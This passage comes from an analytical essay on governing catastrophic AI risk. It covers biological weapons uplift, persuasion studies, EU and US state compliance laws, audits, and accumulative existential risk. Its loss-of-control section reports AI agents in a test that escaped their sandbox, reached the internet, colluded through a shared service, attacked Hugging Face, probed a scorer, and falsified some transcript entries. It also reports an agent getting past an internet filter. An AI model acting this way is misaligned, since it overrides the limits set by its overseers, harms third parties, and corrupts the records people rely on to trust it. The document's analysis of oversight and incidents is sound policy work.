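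How much a 1.4-fold increase matters depends on the size of the risk it multiplies. Suppose a country could expect one successful biological attack every 50 years, killing a million people. If AI raised the chance of an attack by the same factor as the chance of completing a laboratory task, which is a large assumption, the country could expect one every 36 years, and average deaths would rise from 20,000 to 28,000 a year. Across the plausible range for the increase, the interval would be anywhere from 19 to 68 years. The trial is therefore compatible both with AI making no difference and with AI making the danger far worse.

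Anthropic's own assessments seem to conflict with the finding that beginners who used AI completed the central tasks no more often than those who didn't. The company tests its models separately against two thresholds, CB-1 for help with known chemical and biological weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones. In 2026 it judged that its most capable models had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

Part of the answer is that the trial and the threshold concern different models and different people. The participants used models from mid-2025, whereas Anthropic was judging models from 2026. Most participants were undergraduates who had four hours of training in using AI and weren't allowed to study at home. Forty per cent of those with AI never uploaded an image for it to analyse. The models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials, which a trained biologist might notice but a beginner might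 not. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A determined group with some training, more time and better models could get a lot more out of AI, and Hong and colleagues warn against reading their results as a worst-case estimate.

A threshold also has a different purpose from a trial. Researchers usually report an effect only if they are fairly sure it isn't due to chance, but a company deciding on safeguards can't wait for that much certainty when the possible harm is so large. The trial ended in August 2025 and its results appeared the following February. A developer that waited for such results before protecting a model would have released it without those protections months earlier.

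The threshold for known weapons covers helping someone repeat work that others have already done, as a good tutor helps a student repeat a published experiment. The threshold for novel weapons covers help with new research, which may fail even for experts, so a model could be a capable tutor and still be of little use for it.

A developer controls what its model is trained on and how it answers, and can notice a suspicious series of questions, but it can't tell whether the person asking has a laboratory. The researchers in the trial supplied the equipment and materials. A real attacker would have to obtain them, which gives suppliers and governments a chance to intervene. Governments can also restrict access to dangerous pathogens, watch for outbreaks and pay for vaccines. These measures work whichever model the attacker used.

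Glasswing has no close equivalent in biology. A software company can sometimes fix a flaw within days and send the patch to every customer, whereas a vaccine against a new virus takes months at best, and people have to be willing to take it. The case for national-security treatment therefore applies better to biological weapons than to most cyberattacks, even though the evidence that AI helps attackers is weaker for biological weapons.

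### Loss of control

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems, although nobody had told them to.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent attacks software and retrieves hidden data to prove it succeeded. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment that should have kept it away from the internet and from other agents. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had left out some of the safeguards it uses in its public products. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents rarely gave up, even on the 198 of the 898 tasks that none of the company's models had ever solved.

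The agents could all download software from one shared internal service, and some found a way to leave messages for others through it. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. Agents also used the service to reach the internet, where they found login details for Hugging Face that other people had left exposed. About 700 agents took part in the attack, which reached parts of the company's production systems between 11 and 13 July.

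The agents had already worked out how to produce the hidden data. Their written reasoning shows that they expected an automated scorer to check whether they had obtained it in the intended way, and they spent most of their attack on Hugging Face finding out how that scorer worked. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

The incident looks in many ways like an ordinary failure of containment, which a compliance programme exists to catch. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises the chances that the company missed, and IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to gaps in monitoring and governance. The dates in OpenAI's technical report support them:

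| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected agents probing the internal network | On-call staff investigated and advised that the test could continue |
| 5 July | Staff found that someone or something had taken administrator control of the shared service | OpenAI repaired the service and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
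| 19 July | An alert flagged suspicious activity | OpenAI began stopping the tests and linked them to Hugging Face the next day |

Different people had different pieces of the information, and nobody put them together in time. The airline's baggage error in the earlier example had a similar cause. OpenAI's remedies are also familiar ones. It is setting clearer rules about who may stop a test, and staff who receive the most severe alerts must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. It also found that its public product's instructions and software could reduce agents' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

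These estimates may be optimistic. OpenAI used lessons from the incident to improve its monitors, so their success on that incident doesn't show how well they would detect a new kind of misbehaviour. A hundredfold reduction also helps less when agents can recruit one another. If it had left 7 attackers instead of 700, any of those 7 could still have posted a method for other agents to copy.

On the other reading, the lapses explain how the agents got out but not why hundreds of them tried, since a spreadsheet program in the same sandbox would not have tried to leave. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task and then joined it anyway. Some risked failing the test themselves by running experiments to get information for the group. About 7 per cent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained at least one false entry, in which the agent appeared to run one command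 but ran another. False entries are a particular problem for compliance because auditors and investigators depend on accurate records.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" about loss of control and traced part of the behaviour to training that had rewarded elaborate cheating. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers doubt that better security alone will prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies.

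This falls far short of a permanent loss of human control. The agents were trying to pass a test, and their attempts to falsify records were small and aimed at the automated scorer rather than people. Some agents refused to take part. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and described it as fairly cautious.

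The evidence can't show how much further the agents might have gone. OpenAI and the outside investigators agreed not to examine whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances, or whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI also chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove confidential information, although the investigators wrote that the removals hid nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. The investigators had six days on site and relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts.

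The two readings are compatible. Ordinary carelessness let the agents out, and what they did next is a reason to expect the same carelessness to do more harm with a stronger model. But the readings lead to different remedies. Someone who accepts only the first would improve the alerts and sandboxes and carry on. Someone who also accepts the second would want evidence that training had changed the agents' behaviour, because agents that can falsify records may eventually defeat the alerts.

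For now the company holds nearly all the controls. It trains the model, builds the sandbox, reads the transcripts and can stop the test. An intelligence agency could do none of this from outside. But Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and didn't hear from OpenAI until the 20th. If the victim had been a power company in a rival country, its government would have spent those four days deciding whether to treat the intrusion as a hostile act. METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent investigators examine the worst ones. Governments could require both, and they could pass warnings to other countries, which a company is poorly placed to do.

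### Mass persuasion

Persuasion is harder to classify than a cyberattack because it is usually legal. Campaigns, charities and advertisers do it every day, and it need not harm anyone. The concern is that AI could do it better than people and on a far larger scale.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested the first part of this concern in four experiments with 6,923 people. In three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI model or a person, and rated it again. The researchers paid the human persuaders well and offered prizes of up to £1,000. They also let the debaters, who included four world champions, choose the topics and prepare.

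The AI models moved opinions further than every group of people:

| Human persuaders | How much further AI moved opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 4.1 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity, and AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting them to donate.

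The models' main advantage seems to have been how much they could write. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the models produced 294 words almost immediately. When the researchers made the models write short replies at human speed, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was. False claims worked about as well as true ones, and participants could hardly tell the two apart.

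Most of the effect wore off. When the researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who replied. The effect of the human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. They could no longer detect an effect on donations after about four and a half months.

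The effect on an election would depend on timing and reach. Suppose 10 million people vote and a campaign's chatbot talks to 500,000 of them. Suppose also that each point on the scale means one person in 100 switches from one candidate to the other, which the study doesn't show and which is probably too high. If the conversations happen just before the vote, 64,500 people switch and the margin changes by about 1.3 percentage points. If they happen ten months earlier, 9,500 people switch and the margin changes by about 0.2 points. Either change could decide a close election, but the campaign would first have to get half a million voters to chat with its bot, typically for about 14 minutes, and the participants in the study were paid to do that.

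A developer has some unusually simple controls available. It could check facts before the model states them, or limit the length and speed of replies in political conversations, which removed the model's persuasive advantage over people in the experiment. But shorter replies would be less useful to a student who wanted a thorough explanation of a tax policy. Labelling messages as AI-generated would probably help less, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labels didn't make messages less persuasive.

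But a developer often can't tell who is behind a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that both political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to exchange messages with voters. A local party and a foreign intelligence service could give a model identical instructions to argue for lower fuel taxes. The party is engaged in ordinary politics, for which the company needs a product policy that treats parties fairly. The intelligence service is engaged in foreign interference, which only a government may be able to identify, possibly from intercepted messages or payments. If an agency shares the account names, the company can close the accounts without deciding which arguments about fuel tax are acceptable.

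Neither developers nor governments are neutral about political persuasion. A developer could quietly decide which positions its models will argue well, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that this could give a few suppliers great influence even if every campaign had equal access. A government has its own candidates in elections, and if it could treat political persuasion as a national-security threat, it might use that power against its opponents. Scholars of securitisation describe this danger. The case for involving security agencies is therefore strongest where the sponsor is foreign and hidden, and weak for persuasion in general.

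On this evidence, at least, mass persuasion is also the least likely of the four risks to be existential by itself, because its effects fade and opponents can argue back. It could still contribute to a loss of control. Hackenburg and colleagues note that an AI system with its own aims might try to persuade its auditors, and it would need to persuade far fewer auditors than voters.

### How a risk moves across the line

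AISI reported that two years before Mythos Preview, the best models could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks. A developer at that time could reasonably treat hacking as one more kind of misuse for its filters to catch. By April 2026 the same risk involved banks, software companies and government officials because the models had become better at hacking, although the law and the developer's type of business hadn't changed much.

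The pace makes it difficult for a company to notice when this has happened, because a risk assessment could be badly out of date before the next one is due. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and then Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded the faster trend. A company that reviews its risk register once a year would find models about 2.8 times as capable at each review on the slower estimate, and about 5.9 times on the faster one. Harm doesn't rise in proportion to this measure, however, and AISI couldn't yet tell whether the latest results were a new trend or a single jump.

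The risk depends on how widely available capable models are, as well as on what they can do, because an attacker refused by one developer can use another's model. Anthropic wrote in April that capabilities like those of Mythos Preview would soon spread, and OpenAI expects other developers' models, including open-source ones, to reach the level of its July agents soon. Protection would then depend more on software patches, policing and public health.

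Compliance programmes can also become able to manage part of a risk again. In April Anthropic said it needed better safeguards before it could widely offer models with advanced cyber abilities. On 6 October it announced three tiers of access through which security professionals can apply to use these abilities in its most capable models. Checking applicants and assigning them to tiers is ordinary compliance work, and it is practical because the company can now block dangerous requests from everyone else. It will remain so only as long as the blocks work and no open-weight model offers the same abilities without them.

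| Risk | What a company controls | What states can add | What would move it further towards states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Testing before release; who gets access; blocks on dangerous requests; repair of its own software | Arrest of attackers; disclosure of flaws they have kept secret; power to pause a release | An open-weight model as capable as the restricted ones |
| Biological weapons | What the model knows and answers; closure of suspicious accounts | Control of pathogens and laboratories; intelligence on attackers; detection of outbreaks; vaccines | Models that get beginners through the laboratory steps where most now fail, or that help experts design novel weapons |
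| Loss of control | Training; isolation; monitoring; the decision to stop a test | Compulsory incident reports; independent investigation; warnings to other countries | Agents that can falsify records or resist shutdown without detection |
| Mass persuasion | Accuracy, length and speed of replies; rules for political use | Exposure of hidden foreign sponsors; enforcement of election law | Cheap models that hold repeated conversations with millions of voters and have lasting effects |

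## Can catastrophic risk be governed by compliance duties?

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have all written compliance duties for extreme AI risks, which suggests that lawmakers think compliance programmes can help manage them. Their rules require developers of frontier models to write policies, run tests and report incidents, much as banks do. All four sets of rules build on the frontier safety framework, a document that AI companies devised for themselves.

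### How a frontier safety framework works

In a framework, a developer decides in advance what it will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. It chooses a capability as the threshold, such as helping someone with basic training to make a known biological weapon, and a way of testing for it. If a model stays below the threshold, the developer releases it as usual. If the model crosses the threshold, or staff can't rule that out, the developer must first add the safeguard it promised, such as filters on biology questions or better protection of the weights against theft.

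OpenAI applied its framework to GPT-6 Astra in 2026. On 7 August, according to Reuters, the company said it couldn't rule out that the unreleased model had reached the "critical" threshold for cyber capability, and it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had crossed the threshold. This changed the terms of the release but didn't prevent it. Two days later OpenAI began releasing the model to selected customers, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

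In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a stronger promise from its policy, to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change has a reasonable argument behind it. If the closest rival is one month behind and less careful, a three-month pause gives that rival a two-month lead, and the public may be no safer. But a company far ahead loses little by pausing and hardly needs a promise to make it do so. The promise now lapses when the race is closest, which is when a company is most tempted to cut corners. Tallarita described this competitive pressure after the OpenAI board crisis.

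Both companies nevertheless stopped some of their work later in the year. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its latest models for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned such run until 28 August. Anthropic reported on 31 August that it had halted external cyber tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got past an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause all other training, testing and operation in which its most capable models used tools. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

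The companies interrupted some very expensive work, so their programmes have a practical effect. But several of the pauses came after an incident, not after an early warning from a threshold. Each company also decided for itself what to pause and when it was safe to resume.

### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. Since August 2025, the developer of such a model has had to test it, including by trying to make it misbehave. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and tampering.

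The details are in a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary. Meta declined to sign in 2025, but the Act still applies to it, so it has to show in some other way that it complies. The code's chapter on safety and security lists four risks that every signatory must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Signatories write a framework and define how much of each risk they would accept. They may go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, and they must send the Commission's AI Office a report on it by the time they release it.

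In April 2026, Just Security objected that neither the Act nor the code specifies how far a company must reduce a risk, by what means, or how to measure the reduction. The Commission gained its enforcement powers that August and can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, so it can overrule a company's judgement about what is acceptable. But it has no agreed level of safety to apply, and a developer doesn't need its approval before releasing a model.

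### The laws of three American states

California's SB 53 applies most of its duties to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the text in AGORA, such a developer must publish a framework covering ten subjects, including its thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, and the risk that a model used inside the company will evade oversight. It must publish a summary of a new frontier model's catastrophic risks by the day it releases the model. It must normally send the state a confidential summary of the risks from internal use every three months. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who work on these risks from retaliation if they report a serious danger.

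SB 53 requires a developer to describe its approach and then follow it, but sets no minimum level of safety. A developer can weaken its framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days, so California's law would permit a change like the one Anthropic made in February. The main legal limit is that a developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether it follows its framework.

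The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027 and copies much of the Californian law. Developers have only 72 hours to report an incident, and they must describe their methods "in detail". A new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive the reports and can write further rules. The legislature first passed a stricter bill. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that it would have required developers to publish safety plans before releasing a model, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The maximum fines in the final version are a tenth as large. The governor signed that version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

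New York also forbids a large developer to operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. This resembles a licence, but the statement must list only the developer's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and need not say anything about the safety of its models. The Act gives the office no express power to reject a statement because a model is dangerous. A developer that operates without a current statement can be liable for $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, on top of any fees it owes.

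Illinois followed on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the state acted despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to such laws. The Illinois House passed the bill by 110 votes to none, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The law contains a similar disclosure statement and also requires an annual audit by an independent third party, which neither California nor New York requires. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that most of the law takes effect in January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and undergo an audit begin a year later.

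| Rules | Main duties | Who checks | Can anyone stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | The Commission's AI Office; often outside evaluators, under the code | Not through advance approval, but the Commission can restrict or recall a model |
| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework; report on each model; report incidents within 15 days | The Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports; the attorney general can sue | No |
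| New York RAISE Act | Much the same, with incident reports within 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; the attorney general | Only for want of a disclosure statement |
| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same as New York, plus an annual audit | An outside auditor; the state's emergency agency; the attorney general | Only for want of a disclosure statement |

The laws differ more in their penalties than in their duties. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, California's maximum fine of $1 million equals about 26 minutes of revenue. The $3 million that New York and Illinois can seek for a repeated violation equals about 80 minutes, and the EU's maximum equals about 11 days. A company could treat the American fines as a business expense, as Hernández predicted for penalties of this kind, although a public lawsuit over safety might cost it more in lost customers.

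All of these rules also leave out much of what governments do. The state laws do not count lawful federal government activity as a catastrophic risk, and the AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national-security purposes. A government agency that used a frontier model dangerously but lawfully would largely fall outside these rules.

### The White House Accord

The federal government has no comparable law. A presidential order of June 2026 offers voluntary review of frontier models before release. On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump called morally binding. Infosecurity Magazine notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that it came after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had each disclosed that their models had reached beyond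 their test environments.

The companies promised four layers of control. The National Law Review observes that many corporate compliance programmes already have this structure. The closest comparison is with how American public companies have had to check their accounts since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after frauds at Enron and WorldCom.

| Layer | For a company's accounts | Under the Accord |
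|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Two managers must approve any large payment | Staff monitor models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and for hacking |
| Internal checking | Internal auditors test whether both managers really approve | A separate team tests whether the monitoring works and whether staff fix problems |
| External auditor | An accounting firm examines the accounts and publishes its opinion | An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls |
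| Board committee | Independent directors hire the accounting firm and hear its findings | Independent directors receive the reports and see that the company fixes problems |

Each layer should catch failures in the others. If an engineer switches off a monitoring tool because it slows down a training run, the internal team should notice that the alerts have stopped. If the chief executive then tells the team to wait until after the launch, the external auditor should find the gap, and the board committee has the authority to overrule the chief executive. A committee that received every team's reports might have connected OpenAI's early warnings before the attack on Hugging Face, but only if it met often enough.

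The Accord also covers risks that, under the simple distinction, states would handle. The companies promised to monitor the "alignment" of their models, meaning whether the models act as people intend, and to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. This makes loss of control, at least on a small scale, a matter for companies' internal controls. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the approach as light regulation, which Trump called "self-policing".

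### What would an auditor check?

Financial audits work because accounting rules define terms such as revenue and debt, so two competent auditors who examine the same company should report roughly the same profit. Under the Accord, the auditor assesses whether controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what they are intended to do. A filter designed to block half of all dangerous questions is operating as intended if it blocks half. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories have no common testing method, though they agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

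An auditor in Illinois will have more to check, because the law lists what a framework must cover, but the developer still writes the framework. Suppose two developers each find that a new model raises a beginner's chance of completing a dangerous laboratory task by 50 per cent. Developer A's framework requires extra safeguards if the increase reaches 20 per cent, and Developer B's only if it reaches 100 per cent. Both release their models without the extra safeguards. A has broken its framework and could be fined up to $1 million, whereas B has complied, even though the danger to the public is the same. The risk of a fine might well lead A to promise less in the next year's framework.

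According to the National Law Review, leaving the details open has an advantage. A rule that specified how to build a model could soon be obsolete, while a duty to have effective controls and submit them to independent tests might last much longer. This is a good argument against prescribing particular filters, but a weaker one against prescribing a result. A regulator could require, for instance, that a team of ten skilled testers with 200 hours each fail to extract a usable plan for a known biological weapon. That requirement would stay the same even if the developer changed its safeguards every month. Someone would still have to decide whether ten testers and 200 hours are enough.

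Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the Accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Developers could therefore keep the promise with assessments of very different quality. One might hire the firm that helped design its safeguards, or agree a scope that excludes the largest risks. Desai runs Schellman, which sells such assessments, so she would profit from strict standards that favoured established firms. But The National Law Review found the same omissions.

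The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, although the developer can forbid note-taking and require the auditor to read the material on the developer's premises. The lead auditor signs the report, which must explain any significant departure from the law's requirements. The developer then publishes a redacted copy.

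But the developer still chooses the auditor, pays it, and can hire a different one next year. In 2000 Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services, and the fraud came to light the following year. The pressure to please clients may be worse in AI, because there are so few large frontier developers. An auditing firm with five such clients would lose a fifth of its business if it offended one of them.

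Economists have tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment that Esther Duflo and colleagues published in 2013, some factories instead received an auditor at random. The auditor earned a fixed fee from a common pool, and other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. New York and Illinois already plan to charge large developers for the cost of administering their laws, so a common pool for auditors would be a small step. However, the remedy would work less well for AI until there is a standard for judging whether a model is dangerous. An inspector can show that a pollution reading was wrong by repeating it, but a second evaluation of a model may differ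 from the first simply because honest evaluators disagree about what counts as dangerous.

An audit also needs to have consequences. When an accounting firm refuses to approve a company's accounts, investors sell and lenders ask questions. In Illinois, the public can read a summary of a bad report and the attorney general can seek a fine, but no provision of the law halts a release because of a bad report. The Accord doesn't require the company to publish the report at all, and it doesn't specify what the board committee must do when an auditor finds a serious problem.

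The committee could still change directors' behaviour, because under the *Caremark* decisions directors who have received an auditor's report can't easily claim that nobody warned them. This would matter more if the company were subject to stricter safety laws.

### A power to stop releases

Critics want someone other than the developer to make the final decision. Posner, in *It's Time to Regulate Frontier AI the Way We Regulate Drugs*, objects that regulators in California and New York cannot pause a model's deployment or require safeguards. A drug company, by contrast, must prove to the regulator that its product is safe and effective before selling it. Just Security compares its proposed power to a bank stress test, in which regulators check whether a bank could survive a severe shock. It would also consider licensing the largest training runs, because they depend on specialised chips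 from a handful of companies.

California considered a stricter approach in an earlier bill, SB 1047. It would have required safety evaluations and a means of shutting a model down, and would have let the attorney general sue for damages after a catastrophe. Opponents argued that computing power was a poor measure of danger and that the shutdown requirement would discourage open-weight models, whose makers can't switch off other people's copies. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. Just Security argues that a power to pause a model before release would avoid the problem with open-weight models, since the regulator would act while the developer still had the only copy.

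A power over releases would be most useful against misuse, because attackers normally can't use a model until it is released or stolen. It would do much less about loss of control. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing, and Just Security's proposal would leave training and testing alone to avoid slowing innovation. The quarterly reports on internal use under the state laws address this risk more directly, but the state can do little more than read them and pass them on.

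The regulator would also need the standard that auditors lack. Without it, the regulator might approve nearly everything, or it might delay useful models because officials usually get more blame for approving a dangerous product than for delaying a good one.

### What aviation and nuclear power have that AI lacks

Defenders of compliance duties can point out that airlines and nuclear power stations also face disasters too rare to count, and control them with manuals, inspections, training records and incident reports. This is a strong reply to the view that compliance only suits small, frequent failures. Whether it applies to AI depends on how those industries control such disasters.

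Designers of large airliners aim to make any failure that would destroy the aircraft rarer than about once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can test an aircraft for a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years, so engineers measure how often the parts fail and calculate the risk to the whole aircraft. If an aircraft can fly with any one of three control systems, and each system fails once in 1,000 hours, the chance that all three fail in the same hour is (1/1,000)^3, or one in a billion. The calculation is valid only if the failures are independent. In 1989 a disintegrating engine on a United Airlines DC-10 disabled all three hydraulic systems at once, and the aircraft crashed at Sioux City, Iowa.

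AI developers also use several layers of protection, but they can't assume that the layers fail independently. Suppose the model's refusals, a separate filter and account monitoring each miss 1 per cent of dangerous requests. If they failed independently, one request in a million would get through. But a phrasing that disguises the request from the model may also disguise it from the filter. If the filter misses half of the requests that get past the model, and monitoring misses half of the rest, one request in 400 gets through, which is 2,500 times as many. Attackers will deliberately look for such a phrasing, so these failures won't be random like those of a hydraulic pipe.

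Both industries also learn from near misses. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports from American pilots and air-traffic controllers, mostly about events in which nobody was hurt. The state AI laws also require reports, but they define a critical safety incident narrowly. The theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Other incidents count only if the harm is catastrophic, or if the model deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such deception. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it could have qualified only as deception, and OpenAI might have argued that its agents were trying to fool an automated scorer rather than their developer. A reporting system that omits most near misses lacks much of what makes aviation safe. New York's office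 could partly correct this, because the RAISE Act lets it consider additional reporting requirements.

Unlike airliners and reactors, AI models don't need official approval before they operate. But a model is easier to withdraw if its developer runs it on its own servers and hasn't published the weights, because the developer can switch it off for everyone within minutes. In 2019 regulators had to ground hundreds of Boeing 737 MAX aircraft around the world after two crashes had killed 346 people.

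A strong regulator also has to understand the technology. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and China and the EU grounded the aircraft before the United States did. In AI, expertise and legal authority are mostly in different institutions. The British and American testing institutes know how to evaluate frontier models but cannot order a developer to do anything, while New York's new office will have some legal authority but belongs to a department that supervises banks and insurers. The European Commission has the best combination of legal powers, but it will need technical staff who can challenge the developers' experts.

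OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues for a federal role on the ground that no company can replicate the government's access to classified intelligence or its expertise in defence against weapons of mass destruction. Nuclear power shows how a regulator can use such knowledge. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission draws on intelligence to describe the attackers that a plant's guards must be able to defeat, and stages mock attacks to test the guards. Defence against an enemy state remains the government's responsibility, not the operator's.

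A regulator could do the same for AI by requiring, for example, that a developer's safeguards withstand a group with two trained biologists, $100,000 and six months. Government analysts would need threat analysis to choose those figures, and the developer would need a compliance programme to meet them. Auditors could then check the developer against a standard it had not written itself. The American state laws set no such standard, but they already require the frameworks, reports and, in Illinois, audits through which a regulator could apply one.

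The comparison is most convincing for catastrophes of the size the state laws describe. An air crash that killed 51 people would meet California's threshold, and the industry would investigate it and change its procedures. Aviation became safe partly through thousands of such investigations, and nuclear operators changed their training and design after the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. The comparison is less convincing for existential risks, because neither industry has had to prevent a first accident that would leave nobody alive to investigate it.

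## Are ordinary and existential risks separate in kind?

Some researchers think an existential catastrophe could build up from harms that compliance programmes already handle, such as fraud, false information and invasions of privacy, rather than being the single enormous accident that the comparison with aviation implies. Others accept that AI could help cause a sudden disaster, but think software patches, disease surveillance and ordinary law would protect people better than emergency powers. Both groups reject the division between risks for compliance officers and risks for security agencies, although they disagree about how dangerous AI is.

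### Decisive and accumulative risk

In a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a superintelligent system with the goal of making paperclips takes over the resources it needs and eliminates the people who might switch it off. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive route to catastrophe. She thinks there is also an accumulative route, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until one more shock causes an irreversible collapse.

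Her argument treats the world as a system of connected parts. It has four main steps:

1. AI disrupts several parts of society, including the economy, politics and the armed forces.
2. These parts depend on one another, so trouble in one spreads to others.
3. Some effects strengthen their own causes. For example, a government that watches its citizens more closely provokes resistance, and then responds to the resistance with more surveillance.
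4. As the damage builds up, society becomes less able to repair itself. Beyond some threshold, a shock that it would once have absorbed brings down the whole system, much as the failure of one power station can black out a region whose grid has no spare capacity.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the argument with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of pre-2025 jobs, the richest 0.1 per cent control more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth, and fabricated evidence is so common that rational public debate is almost impossible. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. Because people no longer trust their governments or one another, attempts to restore order fail, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

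The scenario is a thought experiment, and it supports a narrower conclusion than the argument draws. Almost everyone would already want governments to handle the risk of a simultaneous attack on the power grids of three continents. The scenario therefore shows how ordinary harms could determine whether civilisation survives a separate catastrophe, but not that they could end civilisation by themselves.

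Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, as the COVID-19 pandemic demonstrated. The pandemic is evidence that a shock can reach every country, but it doesn't show that countries can't recover. The world economy was growing again in 2021.

She recommends both methods of governance that the usual distinction separates: central, international control of the most advanced AI for sudden catastrophes, and a network of monitoring bodies for accumulating harms. Each body would watch one sector and share what it finds, as financial regulators do when they look for risks to the whole banking system. She argues that different experts now assess social, catastrophic and existential risks separately, so harms that fall between these categories can build up unnoticed.

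### Three safe products and one court

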